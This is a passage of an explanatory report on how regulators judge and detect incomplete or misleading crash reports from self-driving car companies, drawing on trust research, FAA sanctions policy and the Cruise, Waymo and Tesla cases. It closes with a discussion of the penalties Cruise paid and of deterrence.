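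The hiring column is odder, because students were almost as willing to hire an admitted cheat as an admitted incompetent, while a denial that evidence later contradicted lowered the score by about 1.3 points in both cases. On that measure, which offence someone had committed mattered much less than whether they lied about it. I would not rely heavily on the 4.07, since admitted cheats scored only 3.57 in the first experiment, but the penalty for a false denial is large in both rows.

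The two experiments together also show that denial is tempting because it helps a guilty person as long as nobody can check. Denial is risky for a robotaxi company, because its own cars record the evidence and several agencies can demand it. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that refusing to confirm or deny an accusation also works poorly for both kinds of failure. The parallel with Cruise is loose, because the study examined silence after an accusation, whereas Cruise left out a fact that nobody had yet accused it of hiding.

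### Recovery after a lie

Kim and colleagues measured trust at one moment, while *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tracked it over seven rounds of a game played for money. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. The 262 participants were nearly all aged 19 to 22. The experimenters scripted the partner's choices, so every participant saw the partner return nothing in the first two rounds and a fair $9 in every round after that.

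The messages differed between participants. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a false assurance that the partner would return $12. The other half received no message and just saw the partner behave badly. Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to return $9 from then on, an apology, both, or neither.

Among participants who got neither, those who had heard the false assurances were as likely to pass the money in round 3 as those who had not. The groups separated once the partner began to behave well. Deceived participants were 15 percentage points less likely than the others to pass by round 4, and 36 points less likely by round 6. The statistical model estimated an eventual gap of 37 points. Good behaviour repaired most of the damage when the partner had only been selfish, but much less when the partner had also lied.

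A promise raised the chance of passing in round 3 by 58 points if there had been no lie, but by only about 7 after a lie. By the later rounds, the promise no longer mattered for either group. The apology had no significant effect at any stage, although it offered no explanation or compensation and did not mention the lying.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. We can't establish "never" from seven rounds among strangers, and the long-run figure is a projection with a wide margin of error. The deceived participants also lost more money, because the false assurances persuaded more of them to pass it in the early rounds. Those losses may explain some of their later caution, though participants who trusted early also tended to trust more later, which suggests otherwise.

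The game differs from crash reporting in two ways that limit the comparison. The lie in the game was a broken promise about the future, while a misleading report describes the past. Participants also saw their partner's good behaviour whether or not they risked any money, which Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge makes recovery easier. A regulator that suspends a company's permits sees much less of how the company would behave on the road, so trust may recover more slowly than it did in the game.

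Later research mostly supports the distinction between competence and integrity. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi conclude from the literature on organisations that integrity violations erode more trust than competence violations. Fuoli and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and describe a consistent finding that apology works better after failures of skill, and denial works better after accusations of deliberate abuse. The advice about apologies is less settled. Brühl, Basel and Kury (2018), in *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, tested 368 people's reactions to an organisation's ethical failure and found that an apology had both benefits and drawbacks.

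### How far this applies to agencies

The California DMV judges a company under very different conditions from students judging a stranger on film. An agency can demand the logs, question engineers under legal powers and take months to decide, and it has to give reasons that a court may review. It has usually dealt with the company for years, whereas Kim and colleagues deliberately studied people with no shared history. They expected their main result to hold in longer relationships, but their study did not test this.

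The findings about apologies and denials probably apply least well to regulators. In the experiments, people used the applicant's answer to guess whether she was guilty and whether she would do it again. An agency with the full video does not need to guess whether the company is guilty, and it can require as a condition of a permit that the company not do it again.

The finding that a lie slows recovery is more likely to carry over to regulators because an agency, like the participants, has to decide how much weight to give the next statement from a source that misled it. The agency can check more than the participants could, but checking takes staff. Officials may also be harsher than the evidence warrants, because if they accept a company's word a second time and it misleads them again, legislators and the press will blame them as well as the company.

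### How aviation law treats false records

Agencies' written policies show what they do when they are not reacting to a particular scandal. The sanctions policy of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies pilots, mechanics, airlines and aircraft, grades an ordinary violation by severity, on three levels, and by whether the person was careless or acted recklessly or intentionally. Under the FAA (2022) version, a pilot or mechanic faces a suspension of 20 to 60 days for a careless violation of the lowest severity, and 150 to 270 days for an intentional violation of the highest. The agency last changed the policy in January 2026, and that change concerned drones, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations* (2026).

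Pilots can expect a heavier sanction for lying on a medical application than for knowingly breaking a serious flying rule, which usually leads to a suspension of some months. The FAA relies partly on what pilots disclose to judge whether they are medically fit to fly. Its longstanding policy is that an intentionally false statement warrants revoking all of the person's pilot, instructor and medical certificates (FAA, 2020). The person must then normally wait one year before applying for new pilot or instructor certificates. A pilot who knowingly conceals a heart condition can therefore expect to lose their licence. Both violations are deliberate, so intent alone does not explain the difference in sanctions.

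The FAA's policy separates punitive sanctions, such as fines and fixed-period suspensions, which are meant to punish and deter, from remedial ones, such as revocation, which are meant to deal with a safety problem. The law firm Shackelford explains that, in the FAA's view, anyone who intentionally falsifies a record lacks the qualifications to hold any certificate, and that the agency usually revokes by emergency order. By this reasoning, a false medical form also counts against a person's fitness as a mechanic. This is very close to the argument about old crash reports, that one false statement lowers the value of everything else the same source has certified.

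Companies can lose their certificates for the same reason. The FAA revoked the certificate of the charter operator StarFlite after alleging that its managers had made false entries in the training records of at least ten pilots between 2019 and 2024. Halldale's *FAA Revokes Operator Certificate After Systematic Falsification of Pilot Training Records* reports that the entries recorded flight tests that never took place, and that the company flew at least 170 times with pilots who did not meet the requirements. The agency generally prefers to fine airlines, because grounding them disrupts the public's travel. However, StarFlite is an imperfect example of how regulators punish lying, because the false records also put unqualified pilots in the air.

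Fines follow a similar pattern. For a large business, the top range for an ordinary violation in the 2022 policy is $28,500 to $37,377. A large manufacturer that knowingly fails to submit safety-critical information about an airliner faces $800,000 to $1,062,220, at least 21 times as much. But the same range applies to a manufacturer that knowingly presents an aircraft for its first airworthiness certificate when the aircraft does not match the approved design. That offence involves both a false claim and the condition of the aircraft, so the fines do not cleanly separate lies from defects.

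Heavy sanctions for false records may not show how much a regulator distrusts the offender. Because false records are hard to detect, a regulator that catches few offenders may punish them heavily to deter others, whatever it thinks of their trustworthiness. The severity is also partly the FAA's choice. In another article, Shackelford points out that the medical regulation allowed either suspension or revocation, while the FAA's earlier sanction table listed only revocation.

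Aviation law applies its harshest treatment only to intentional falsehood. The Sixth Circuit's *Matt Lawson v. Michael Huerta* (2017), a ruling on a mechanic's appeal, defines this in terms of "knowing misrepresentation". The FAA's newer falsification rule, set out in *Part 139 CertAlert No. 26-01* (2026), makes intentionally false statements grounds for revocation or a fine and covers incorrect statements and omissions in a separate section. AviationPros' *Brett Levanto Explains the FAA's New Rules on Falsification* calls the wording on incorrect information a "tepid admonition". Aviation law therefore supports the claim about lies much more strongly than it supports a claim about every late, careless or incomplete report.

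### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a useful comparison because it involves a persistent technical fault and, so far, no public accusation of misreporting. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency's letter to Waymo, confirms that the investigation followed a media report.

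The car hit nobody, so Waymo had no crash to report, and the source of the news does not mean that the company had hidden anything. When NHTSA opened the investigation, it judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents to be "high", partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and partly because of its conversations with the company.

The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 cases of its own. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would do so and whether it had a software fix. Waymo said it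 had updated its cars by 17 November, but it did not pause the service. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo received its 20th citation in Austin on 1 December.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus would sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. It added that all the affected cars had received new software, but incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, is examining cases from 12 and 14 January 2026 along with the earlier ones and has not yet determined a cause.

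On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the filing (RQ26006) states that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Neither Bot Mutiny's article nor Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentions any allegation that Waymo misled the agency. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* also describes an inquiry into whether the update worked. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

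A year after Waymo's school-bus fault became public, NHTSA was still asking about the software. Cruise lost its California driverless permits 22 days after one crash. We can't conclude from this that candour saved Waymo, because the cases differ in too many other ways. The Cruise car severely injured a woman, while Waymo says its fault has hurt nobody. A state agency suspended Cruise's permits, whereas NHTSA has no permits to suspend.

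Comparing only NHTSA's actions removes one of these differences. The agency investigated both companies, and both recalled their software. NHTSA also separately pursued the contents of Cruise's crash reports, and that matter ended in a consent order. The school-bus inquiry has remained focused on the remedy. This is consistent with NHTSA treating a defect and a misleading report as separate problems, although two companies are very little evidence.

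Waymo's case also shows how a defect can reduce trust without any dishonesty. NHTSA opened a recall query to check the fix instead of taking Waymo's word for it. Waymo's statement that every car had the new software may have been accurate, but its claim about how well the software worked is in more doubt. Waymo told FOX Business that the update had improved its cars' performance beyond that of human drivers (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, 2025). If NHTSA finds that the fix was inadequate, it will have reason to ask for more evidence the next time Waymo declares a problem solved, but no particular reason to think that Waymo's crash reports leave things out.

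Waymo answers criticism over the buses by citing its overall record, which it puts at 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have in the same cities. NPR notes that independent analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. But any such comparison depends on companies reporting their crashes fully. Misleading reports therefore damage the record that a company with a technical defect could otherwise cite in its defence.

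### When a defect matters more

The Cruise case does not prove that misreporting is worse than a technical defect. The DMV suspended the company's permits over both the danger of the cars and the information Cruise had left out, and either ground might have been enough. The DMV acted 11 days after it received the full video rather than immediately, but an agency might reasonably take that long to study a crash and prepare a legal order, so the timing does not settle the question.

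Damage to trust is also different from danger to the public. Suppose one company discovers that its cars sometimes fail to brake for pedestrians at night and tells the regulator the same afternoon, while another files a misleading report about a cracked tail light. The regulator has every reason to believe the first company, so it should take that company's cars off the road at once. Ranking the two companies by honesty alone would be a serious mistake, because the second has given more cause for suspicion but the first company's cars could kill someone that night.

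Many reporting failures do very little damage to trust. When companies mislabelled their driving systems, NHTSA worked with them to correct the data. A form that arrives a day late has many innocent explanations, so it sits near the bottom of the table of omission rates. An omission is strong evidence of dishonesty when the missing fact was important, the company knew it, and an honest company would very probably have reported it.

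Some defects reveal problems beyond a single hazard. If a fault shows that engineers skipped basic tests, the regulator should doubt every part of the software that went through the same process, just as it would doubt other reports from an office that had filed a misleading one. The DMV made a similar inference when it extended its concern about the Cruise crash to the company's test cars. Such a defect is still easier to deal with than misreporting, because the regulator can order tests and look at the results. But if the company runs those tests itself, the regulator has to be able to trust the company's report of them.

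## How do regulators discover that reports are incomplete, late or misleading?

A regulator usually finds a bad report by comparing it with other records, such as the car's video, another agency's file, a police report or a former employee's account. Each kind of record exposes only some failures. Most of the examples below involve Tesla. Since August 2025, NHTSA has been examining crash reports that it says Tesla submitted late, but it has not called them dishonest. Journalists and senators have questioned other safety information from the company.

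### Raw video and logs

Raw recordings are the best check on a company's account of a crash, but a regulator can request them only for crashes it already knows about. NHTSA learned from the full video that a Cruise vehicle had dragged a pedestrian, about an hour before Cruise filed a report that left out the dragging. Investigators can also use logs to determine whether the software, the driver or a remote operator was in control.

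Requests for raw data can also take months. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla cars break traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. In December it sent Tesla a long list of questions, with answers due on 19 January. A week before the deadline, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review and could process about 300 a day, according to The Star's *Tesla gets 5-week extension in US probe of Full Self-Driving traffic violations* (2026). At that rate, the review alone would take four more weeks. Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions about individual incidents at a rate of ten incidents a week, according to an NHTSA memo (2026). The agency extended the deadline to 23 February, and in March it gave Tesla until 13 April for some of the answers.

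Tesla objected that it was answering several investigations at once, including the one into its late reports. Electrek (2026) reported that the company called the volume of requests "unduly burdensome" and said it affected the quality of its responses. That is a fair point, since rushed answers are likely to contain more mistakes, but the cars stay on the road while the agency waits for those answers.

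A company's answers to a regulator can reveal crashes that the regulator had missed, though a request for logs works only if the company can find the right ones. NHTSA found some crashes this way while investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in glare, fog and dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla also told the agency about "internal data and labeling limitations" that had kept the company from consistently identifying all such crashes. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it studied.

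### Comparing what different agencies heard

The California DMV learned from another government agency that the Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Officials at two agencies can find omissions like this without technical skill by comparing what the company told each of them. The comparison fails if the officials never talk, or if the company left the same fact out of both accounts.

California has since made the comparison easier. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) already received copies of whatever robotaxi companies filed with the DMV, but the DMV's detailed collision form did not cover cars on deployment permits, such as the one in the Cruise crash. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (November 2024) requires companies with deployment permits to send the commission their unredacted NHTSA crash reports at the same time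 as they send them to NHTSA. The rule covers crashes while a car is carrying a passenger, driving to a pickup or waiting for a booking. Cruise had proposed this approach in 2023, a few months before its crash, and Waymo supported it.

The rule does not clearly cover every operator. The commission's formal order names only companies in its deployment programme, but another part of the decision extends new deployment duties to companies in its pilot programme that make more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter.

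The rule would not have exposed Cruise's omission, because the commission would have received the same 1-day report as NHTSA, which left out the dragging. The decision's other requirements may be more useful for detection. Companies used to give the commission quarterly totals of collisions, citations and complaints. They must now list each one with its time, place and vehicle, and identify any NHTSA report about a collision. Staff can therefore spot a collision that has no federal report and ask why.

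Companies must also list each time a car in passenger service gets stuck for two minutes or more and needs outside help. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist and then cannot move, the event should appear both in that list and in a crash report. But a company need not submit its list for January to March until 1 May, so a missing crash report from early January could go unnoticed for almost four months.

### Police, hospitals and drivers' complaints

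Police records can alert an agency to a serious crash before the company reports it. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told the county sheriff's office that a driver-assistance system was engaged, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Under Fresh Federal Scrutiny After Model 3 Crashes Into Home*. Claims Journal's *Deadly Tesla Crash Spurs Investigation by US Auto Safety Agency* (2026) reported on 23 June that NHTSA had begun an investigation.

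Police can establish the time, the place and who was hurt, but they usually cannot tell what the software was doing. A driver who blames the car may be right, mistaken or trying to avoid a criminal charge, so someone still has to check the logs.

Hospital records could show that an injury was worse than a company reported, although doctors rarely know whether software was driving. An injured person may also seek treatment days after the crash. The federal form allows for some of this uncertainty by recording alleged injuries. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph. Tesla classified the crash as involving minor injuries with hospitalization and wrote that a rider claimed to have sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

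Drivers' complaints can reveal more incidents than company reports or the media. By December 2025 NHTSA had linked 80 traffic violations to Tesla's Full Self-Driving. By Electrek's count, 62 came from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla's reports and four from the media. Running a red light without hitting anything does not trigger a federal crash report, so the small number from Tesla is not evidence that it hid anything. But an agency that read only company filings would have missed most of these cases.

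### Auditing the dates on Tesla's reports

Officials can easily check for late reports by comparing the date of each crash with the date of its report, even across thousands of filings. This check cannot find crashes that nobody reported or show whether a report's narrative is true. It can also wrongly flag a report as late, since a report filed six months after a crash is still on time if the company has only just learned of the crash.

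NHTSA (2025) found numerous Tesla reports about crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. It submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others one by one. Tesla told the agency that the delays came from a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, a standard process for checking whether a company is following reporting rules.

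The batch fits Tesla's explanation, since repairing a broken data feed could release a backlog all at once, but it would also fit staff having let reports pile up. On 10 October, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter that could help distinguish between these explanations, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). It listed more than 100 reports that might be late and gave Tesla until 21 November to answer. The table sets out the letter's most important requests and how the answers would bear on Tesla's explanation.

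| NHTSA asked for | Answer that would support Tesla | Answer that would count against Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The date Tesla first had notice of each crash | A few days before the report | Weeks or months before the report |
| The dates, cause and affected reports for every relevant outage since August 2021 | Late reports match the outages | Many late reports match no outage |
| How Tesla learned of each crash | Staff found it in recovered data | An employee or another agency had already told Tesla |
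| Tests of faulty communication modules in the cars, and any design changes | Dated tests that found the fault | No sign of the fault in Tesla's records |
| Whether Tesla has finished searching its older data | It has, and late reports have stopped | Old crashes keep turning up |

The date a company received notice of a crash matters most in judging whether its report is late. Suppose an air bag goes off in a crash on 1 March, but a fault blocks access to the car's data. Tesla recovers the data on 5 June and reports the crash on 9 June. If Tesla knew nothing before June, it has met the five-day deadline. But if the driver complained to Tesla on 15 March, the report was due on 20 March despite the data fault, and it arrived 81 days late.

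NHTSA asked Tesla for details about how it had learned of crashes it reported late. Tesla had listed the source for some as an "Internal Data Process Review", so the agency asked what each employee had done to find those crashes and when the first employee heard about them. Other sources Tesla listed were "Employee Verbal Notification" and "NTSB", the federal accident investigator. A broken data feed may explain why Tesla had to learn of a crash from a person, but not why it then waited to file a report.

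NHTSA also used the letter to check for carelessness, asking how Tesla finds out that a reporting system has failed, which offices must repair it and how quickly they must act. Even if Tesla's explanation of the fault is true, the company could have left it unfixed for months because nobody had set up an alert.

In one question, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had read about in *The Independent*. Tesla blamed the crash on a drunk driver. The company may not have had to report it, because no report was required if nobody alleged that driver assistance was in use and Tesla's data showed that it was off. But NHTSA could not have found this crash by auditing report dates, because Tesla had not filed a report.

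The query was still open in early September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, and NHTSA has not announced whether it accepts Tesla's explanation. Tesla also described data problems in the visibility investigation, which gives its explanation some support. But those problems concerned how Tesla labelled and identified crashes, and may not be the same fault.

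The visibility investigation also suggests why lateness matters. Tesla did not report a fatal crash involving Full Self-Driving on 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024. The next day, according to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when a camera's view is impaired. If the crash prompted that work, and Tesla had only just learned of the crash, then its slow detection delayed a safety improvement by about seven months. NHTSA does not say whether either is true.

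### Crashes that destroy the reporting device

In automatic crash reporting, the car detects an impact and sends data over a mobile network, software at the company flags the event, and an employee files the report. A violent crash or a fire can destroy the transmitter before it sends anything. The reporting deadline then doesn't start unless somebody else tells the company about the crash.

The missing crashes are therefore likely to be the worst ones. For example, 1,000 crashes might include 950 minor and 50 severe ones. If the equipment reports 98 per cent of the minor crashes and 60 per cent of the severe ones, the company learns of 961. Its records are about 96 per cent complete, but they lack 20 of the 50 severe crashes.

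Tesla acknowledges in its published safety report that poor mobile coverage and damage to a car's communication systems can prevent it from recording some events, according to the letter from Senator Markey's office. The letter also cites an analysis by Koopman for the claim that Tesla's system received no data after several fatal crashes. A company therefore cannot take a lack of data to mean that no crash occurred, although missing data is not evidence of concealment.

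When a severe crash destroys the equipment that provides a car's data, outside records can still reveal the crash, because police, reporters and lawyers are most likely to notice severe crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla what it does when a complaint or lawsuit alleges something that the car's data do not confirm. The federal order does not allow Tesla to wait for its own data to confirm each claim. If Tesla waits anyway, it could miss the crashes that destroyed the equipment.

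### Redacted reports and what journalists can recover

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025. For most of the service's first year, Tesla marked the narrative in every robotaxi crash report as confidential business information, so NHTSA published the reports without it. Tesla argued that publication would cause it "financial harm" because competitors could use the information to judge its progress, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. NHTSA could still read the narratives, but the redactions prevented witnesses and injured passengers from comparing Tesla's account with what they had seen.

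In May 2026 Tesla made all 17 narratives public. They cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, and every crash happened with a safety monitor in the car.

| What happened, by Tesla's account | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or moving at 6 mph or less | 8 |
| The software drove into a stationary object or parked vehicle | 5 |
| A remote operator drove into a fence or barricade | 2 |
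| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 |
| The car hit a curb after a tyre puncture | 1 |

Thirteen of the crashes caused only property damage and two involved minor injuries. Many of the narratives were favourable to Tesla. Electrek, which had repeatedly criticised the redactions, wrote that most of the crashes were not the software's fault and that hiding this had been a "self-inflicted wound". The software's mistakes included hitting a metal chain, a trailer hitch and a wooden electricity pole, all at 18 mph or less.

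The two remote-operator crashes best show what the redactions had hidden. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward, so its safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barricade. Remote staff at other companies typically advise the software instead of driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla had not coded either crash as remote operation in the public part of the report. It first used that code for a May 2026 crash in Houston, in which a car hit a tree stump, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Before the release, a reader of the public data would probably have blamed the software for crashes that remote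 operators had caused.

By October there were five such crashes. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. This is less alarming than it sounds, because NHTSA's database contains only crashes. Any takeovers that ended safely would not appear in it.

Tesla also changed the injury classification of a July 2025 robotaxi crash. It first reported property damage only, then revised this in December to a minor injury with hospitalization, Dagens reported in February 2026. The released narratives contain one July crash in that category. An SUV hit a robotaxi that was creeping forward at 2 mph, and the safety monitor "later reported pain" and sought a medical evaluation. An injury that appears later is a good reason to revise a report, but whether the revision was on time depends on when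 Tesla heard about the injury, and the narrative doesn't give that date. If the monitor told Tesla in November, an update by 15 December was on time, but if the monitor told Tesla in August, the update was due by 15 September.

Tesla still redacts the narratives of crashes involving its driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crashes, about 85 per cent of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert accepts that this share may partly reflect how many miles Tesla drivers cover with the systems on. NHTSA's chief counsel rules on claims of confidentiality, and Markey and Blumenthal have asked the agency why it lets Tesla withhold so much.

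Journalists have partly worked around the redactions. The public reports still give the city, month, vehicle, speed before the crash and time in UTC. Lambert converts the time to local time, then searches police statements and local news for a fatal crash that matches the details. The method has linked Tesla reports to two crashes in October 2025, one in Arizona and one in Florida. In both, a Tesla had stopped on a freeway before another vehicle hit it, and Tesla had told NHTSA that driver assistance was in use.

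These matches show the public that driver assistance was involved in crashes that the news had covered as ordinary accidents. They do not reveal false reports, since Tesla had filed a report for each crash. Why the cars stopped remains unknown. TechRadar notes that the system may have braked for no reason, or that the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep, in which case the system was right to stop. Journalists could better test for misreporting by starting instead with news of a Tesla crash and looking for the report that should exist, as NHTSA did with the article in *The Independent*.

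### Employees and lawsuits

Employees can reveal what a company knew, which a crash report or video often can't show. Outsiders could have told from the Cruise video alone that the report was incomplete, but only internal messages and interviews showed that staff had discussed the missing fact beforehand.

Former Tesla employees who labelled road video told Reuters they had seen cars crash into a concrete wall, fail to avoid a construction zone and nearly hit children, according to the letter from Senator Markey's office. NHTSA could ask Tesla for the wall footage and check whether the company reported the crash. Companies do not have to report near-misses, so an employee's account may expose a serious danger without showing that any report was wrong. Employees also see only part of a company's work, and some leave with a grievance, so an agency should treat their accounts as reasons to look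 for documents.

Lawsuits can reveal incomplete or misleading reports because a court can order the company to hand over internal records and make its staff testify under oath. An injured person's lawyers may spend years on one crash, and no agency could give that much attention to each of several thousand reports. But lawsuits are slow, they depend on someone suffering enough harm to sue, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence becomes public.

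A lawsuit over a crash can help a regulator long before trial because it puts the company on notice of the crash. NHTSA could compare newly filed lawsuits with its database and ask about any crash that is missing, without anyone having to prove what caused it.

### Tesla's safety figures in Europe

Tesla is also in a dispute over safety statistics, separate from its incident reports. It presented the figures to officials in Sweden and the Netherlands as it sought wider approval for Full Self-Driving in Europe. According to Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, Reuters obtained the correspondence through public-records requests, and independent traffic-safety researchers who looked at the figures called them misleading.

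Tesla told regulators on one slide that cars using Full Self-Driving travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. Researchers said the figure relied on the unrealistic assumption that Teslas using the system would replace every vehicle on US roads, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced.

The senators' letter raises two clearer objections to Tesla's published safety statistics. Tesla compared its own cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features. It also compared Tesla crashes in which an air bag deployed with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a much broader category.

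Comparing one fleet's air-bag crashes with another's tow-away crashes can make the first look safer than it is. If two equally safe fleets each had 100 tow-away crashes per billion miles, with air bags deploying in 40 of them, comparing the first fleet's 40 air-bag crashes with the second's 100 tow-aways would make the first look two and a half times as safe. The senators point out that federal data include a separate air-bag category, which Tesla could have used. They suggest that Tesla may have chosen the misleading comparison on purpose, but a poor comparison does not prove that.

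To resolve this dispute, a regulator would need to know how many miles Tesla's cars had driven with the system on, what kinds of roads they used and which crashes Tesla left out. It could then repeat the calculation with a comparison group of similar cars. Video and logs would not resolve the dispute, because every crash Tesla counted may be real and accurately recorded.

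## What penalties follow misreporting, and what can they achieve?

In 2024, Cruise paid three penalties totalling $2,112,500 for what it had told officials about the October 2023 crash. The company had lost more than $700 million in the third quarter of 2023 alone, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Cruise Offers $75,000 Settlement and Improved Reporting To Settle Probe*. The penalties equalled less than seven hours of losses at that rate, and they hurt Cruise far less than losing its permits did.

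| Authority | Amount | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | 15 days without a full account of the crash |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1,500,000 | Two crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false record intended to influence an investigation |

### How the authorities arrived at these sums

In January 2024, a month before its sanctions hearing was due at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and supply more data, and asked to settle through the commission's dispute-resolution programme. Robert Mason, the administrative law judge, refused. According to the CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), Cruise was the only party to the case and would have been "negotiating against and with itself". Mason also asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500, a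 daily fine in state law, for each of the 15 days on which it had kept the full details from the commission. When he asked again at the hearing, Cruise's president, Craig Glidden, immediately increased the offer to $112,500, Local News Matters reported.

The commission accepted the modified settlement on 20 June, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPED Monthly Activity Report June 2024* (2024). Kachwala and Shepardson reported the sum as the maximum penalty allowable, but it was calculated at the maximum daily rate under one section of the state code, and Mason's January ruling had mentioned two other sections that might have produced a different amount. A daily rate also bases the penalty on how long the commission waited for the missing fact, not on how much that fact mattered. The whole sum came from 15 days at $7,500, so Cruise paid nothing extra for its 24 October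 blog post, which the commission had called misleading. Cruise later removed the post, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for the two incomplete reports. Federal law treats each day of such a violation as a separate violation. The consent order does not show how the fine was calculated, but it comes to roughly $28,000 for each day that each report stood uncorrected. In return, once Cruise had paid and the order had expired, it would face no civil fines over any crash report it had filed under the Standing General Order up to September 2024. By then, Cruise had reviewed its old reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

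The $500,000 criminal fine was a third of NHTSA's, although the charge was more serious because it involved intent. The deferred prosecution agreement lasts three years, and prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. Cruise has already admitted the offence and would have little left to argue in court, so the suspended charge is a bigger threat than the fine.

### What losing the permits cost

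The cost of the suspension is hard to reduce to a single figure. After California suspended Cruise, the company stopped operating across the United States and cut 24 per cent of its staff. General Motors reduced Cruise's funding by $1 billion, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* (2024). Cruise also paid the injured woman a settlement that SFist puts at $8 million, almost four times what it paid the authorities.

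The $1 billion cut is more than 470 times the three penalties combined, but that ratio overstates what misreporting cost Cruise. Some of the cut would probably have followed the dragging even if Cruise had described it honestly, and the California DMV had separately cited the danger of the cars as a reason for suspension. General Motors also had other reasons to save money, since Cruise had lost more than $8 billion since 2016, and GM committed a further $850 million to Cruise by June 2024. Still, if misreporting accounted for a twentieth of the cut, that share would be $50 million, over 20 times what Cruise paid in penalties.

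A fine is also a known sum, and the penalty ends once the company pays it. Cruise could not end its suspension by paying. When it settled with the CPUC, almost eight months after losing its permits, it was still not allowed to carry passengers in driverless cars in California.

### When a fine deters

The usual economic account of deterrence goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). It assumes that an offender compares the gain from an offence with the average penalty. On that view, a company will not conceal a fact if

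chance of detection × penalty > gain from concealment

Suppose a company can avoid a two-week pause in its service, which would cost it $3 million, by leaving a fact out of a report, and it thinks regulators have a 20 per cent chance of finding out. Penalties of $2.1 million, like Cruise's, would then cost it $420,000 on average, far less than it would save by concealing the fact. The penalties would have to exceed $15 million to deter it, and $2.1 million would be too little even if detection were certain. If detection also led to a suspension that cost $100 million, the average cost of concealment would rise above $20 million, and the company would have reason to be honest even if it thought the chance of detection was as low as 3 per cent.

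This model fits Cruise poorly. NHTSA already had the full video when Cruise filed its first report, so detection was close to certain. A bigger fine couldn't have stopped a paralegal from leaving out a fact he didn't know, but it might have persuaded his employers to spend more on checking his work. Penalties can reduce carelessness only in this indirect way, by making mistakes cost a company more than supervision.

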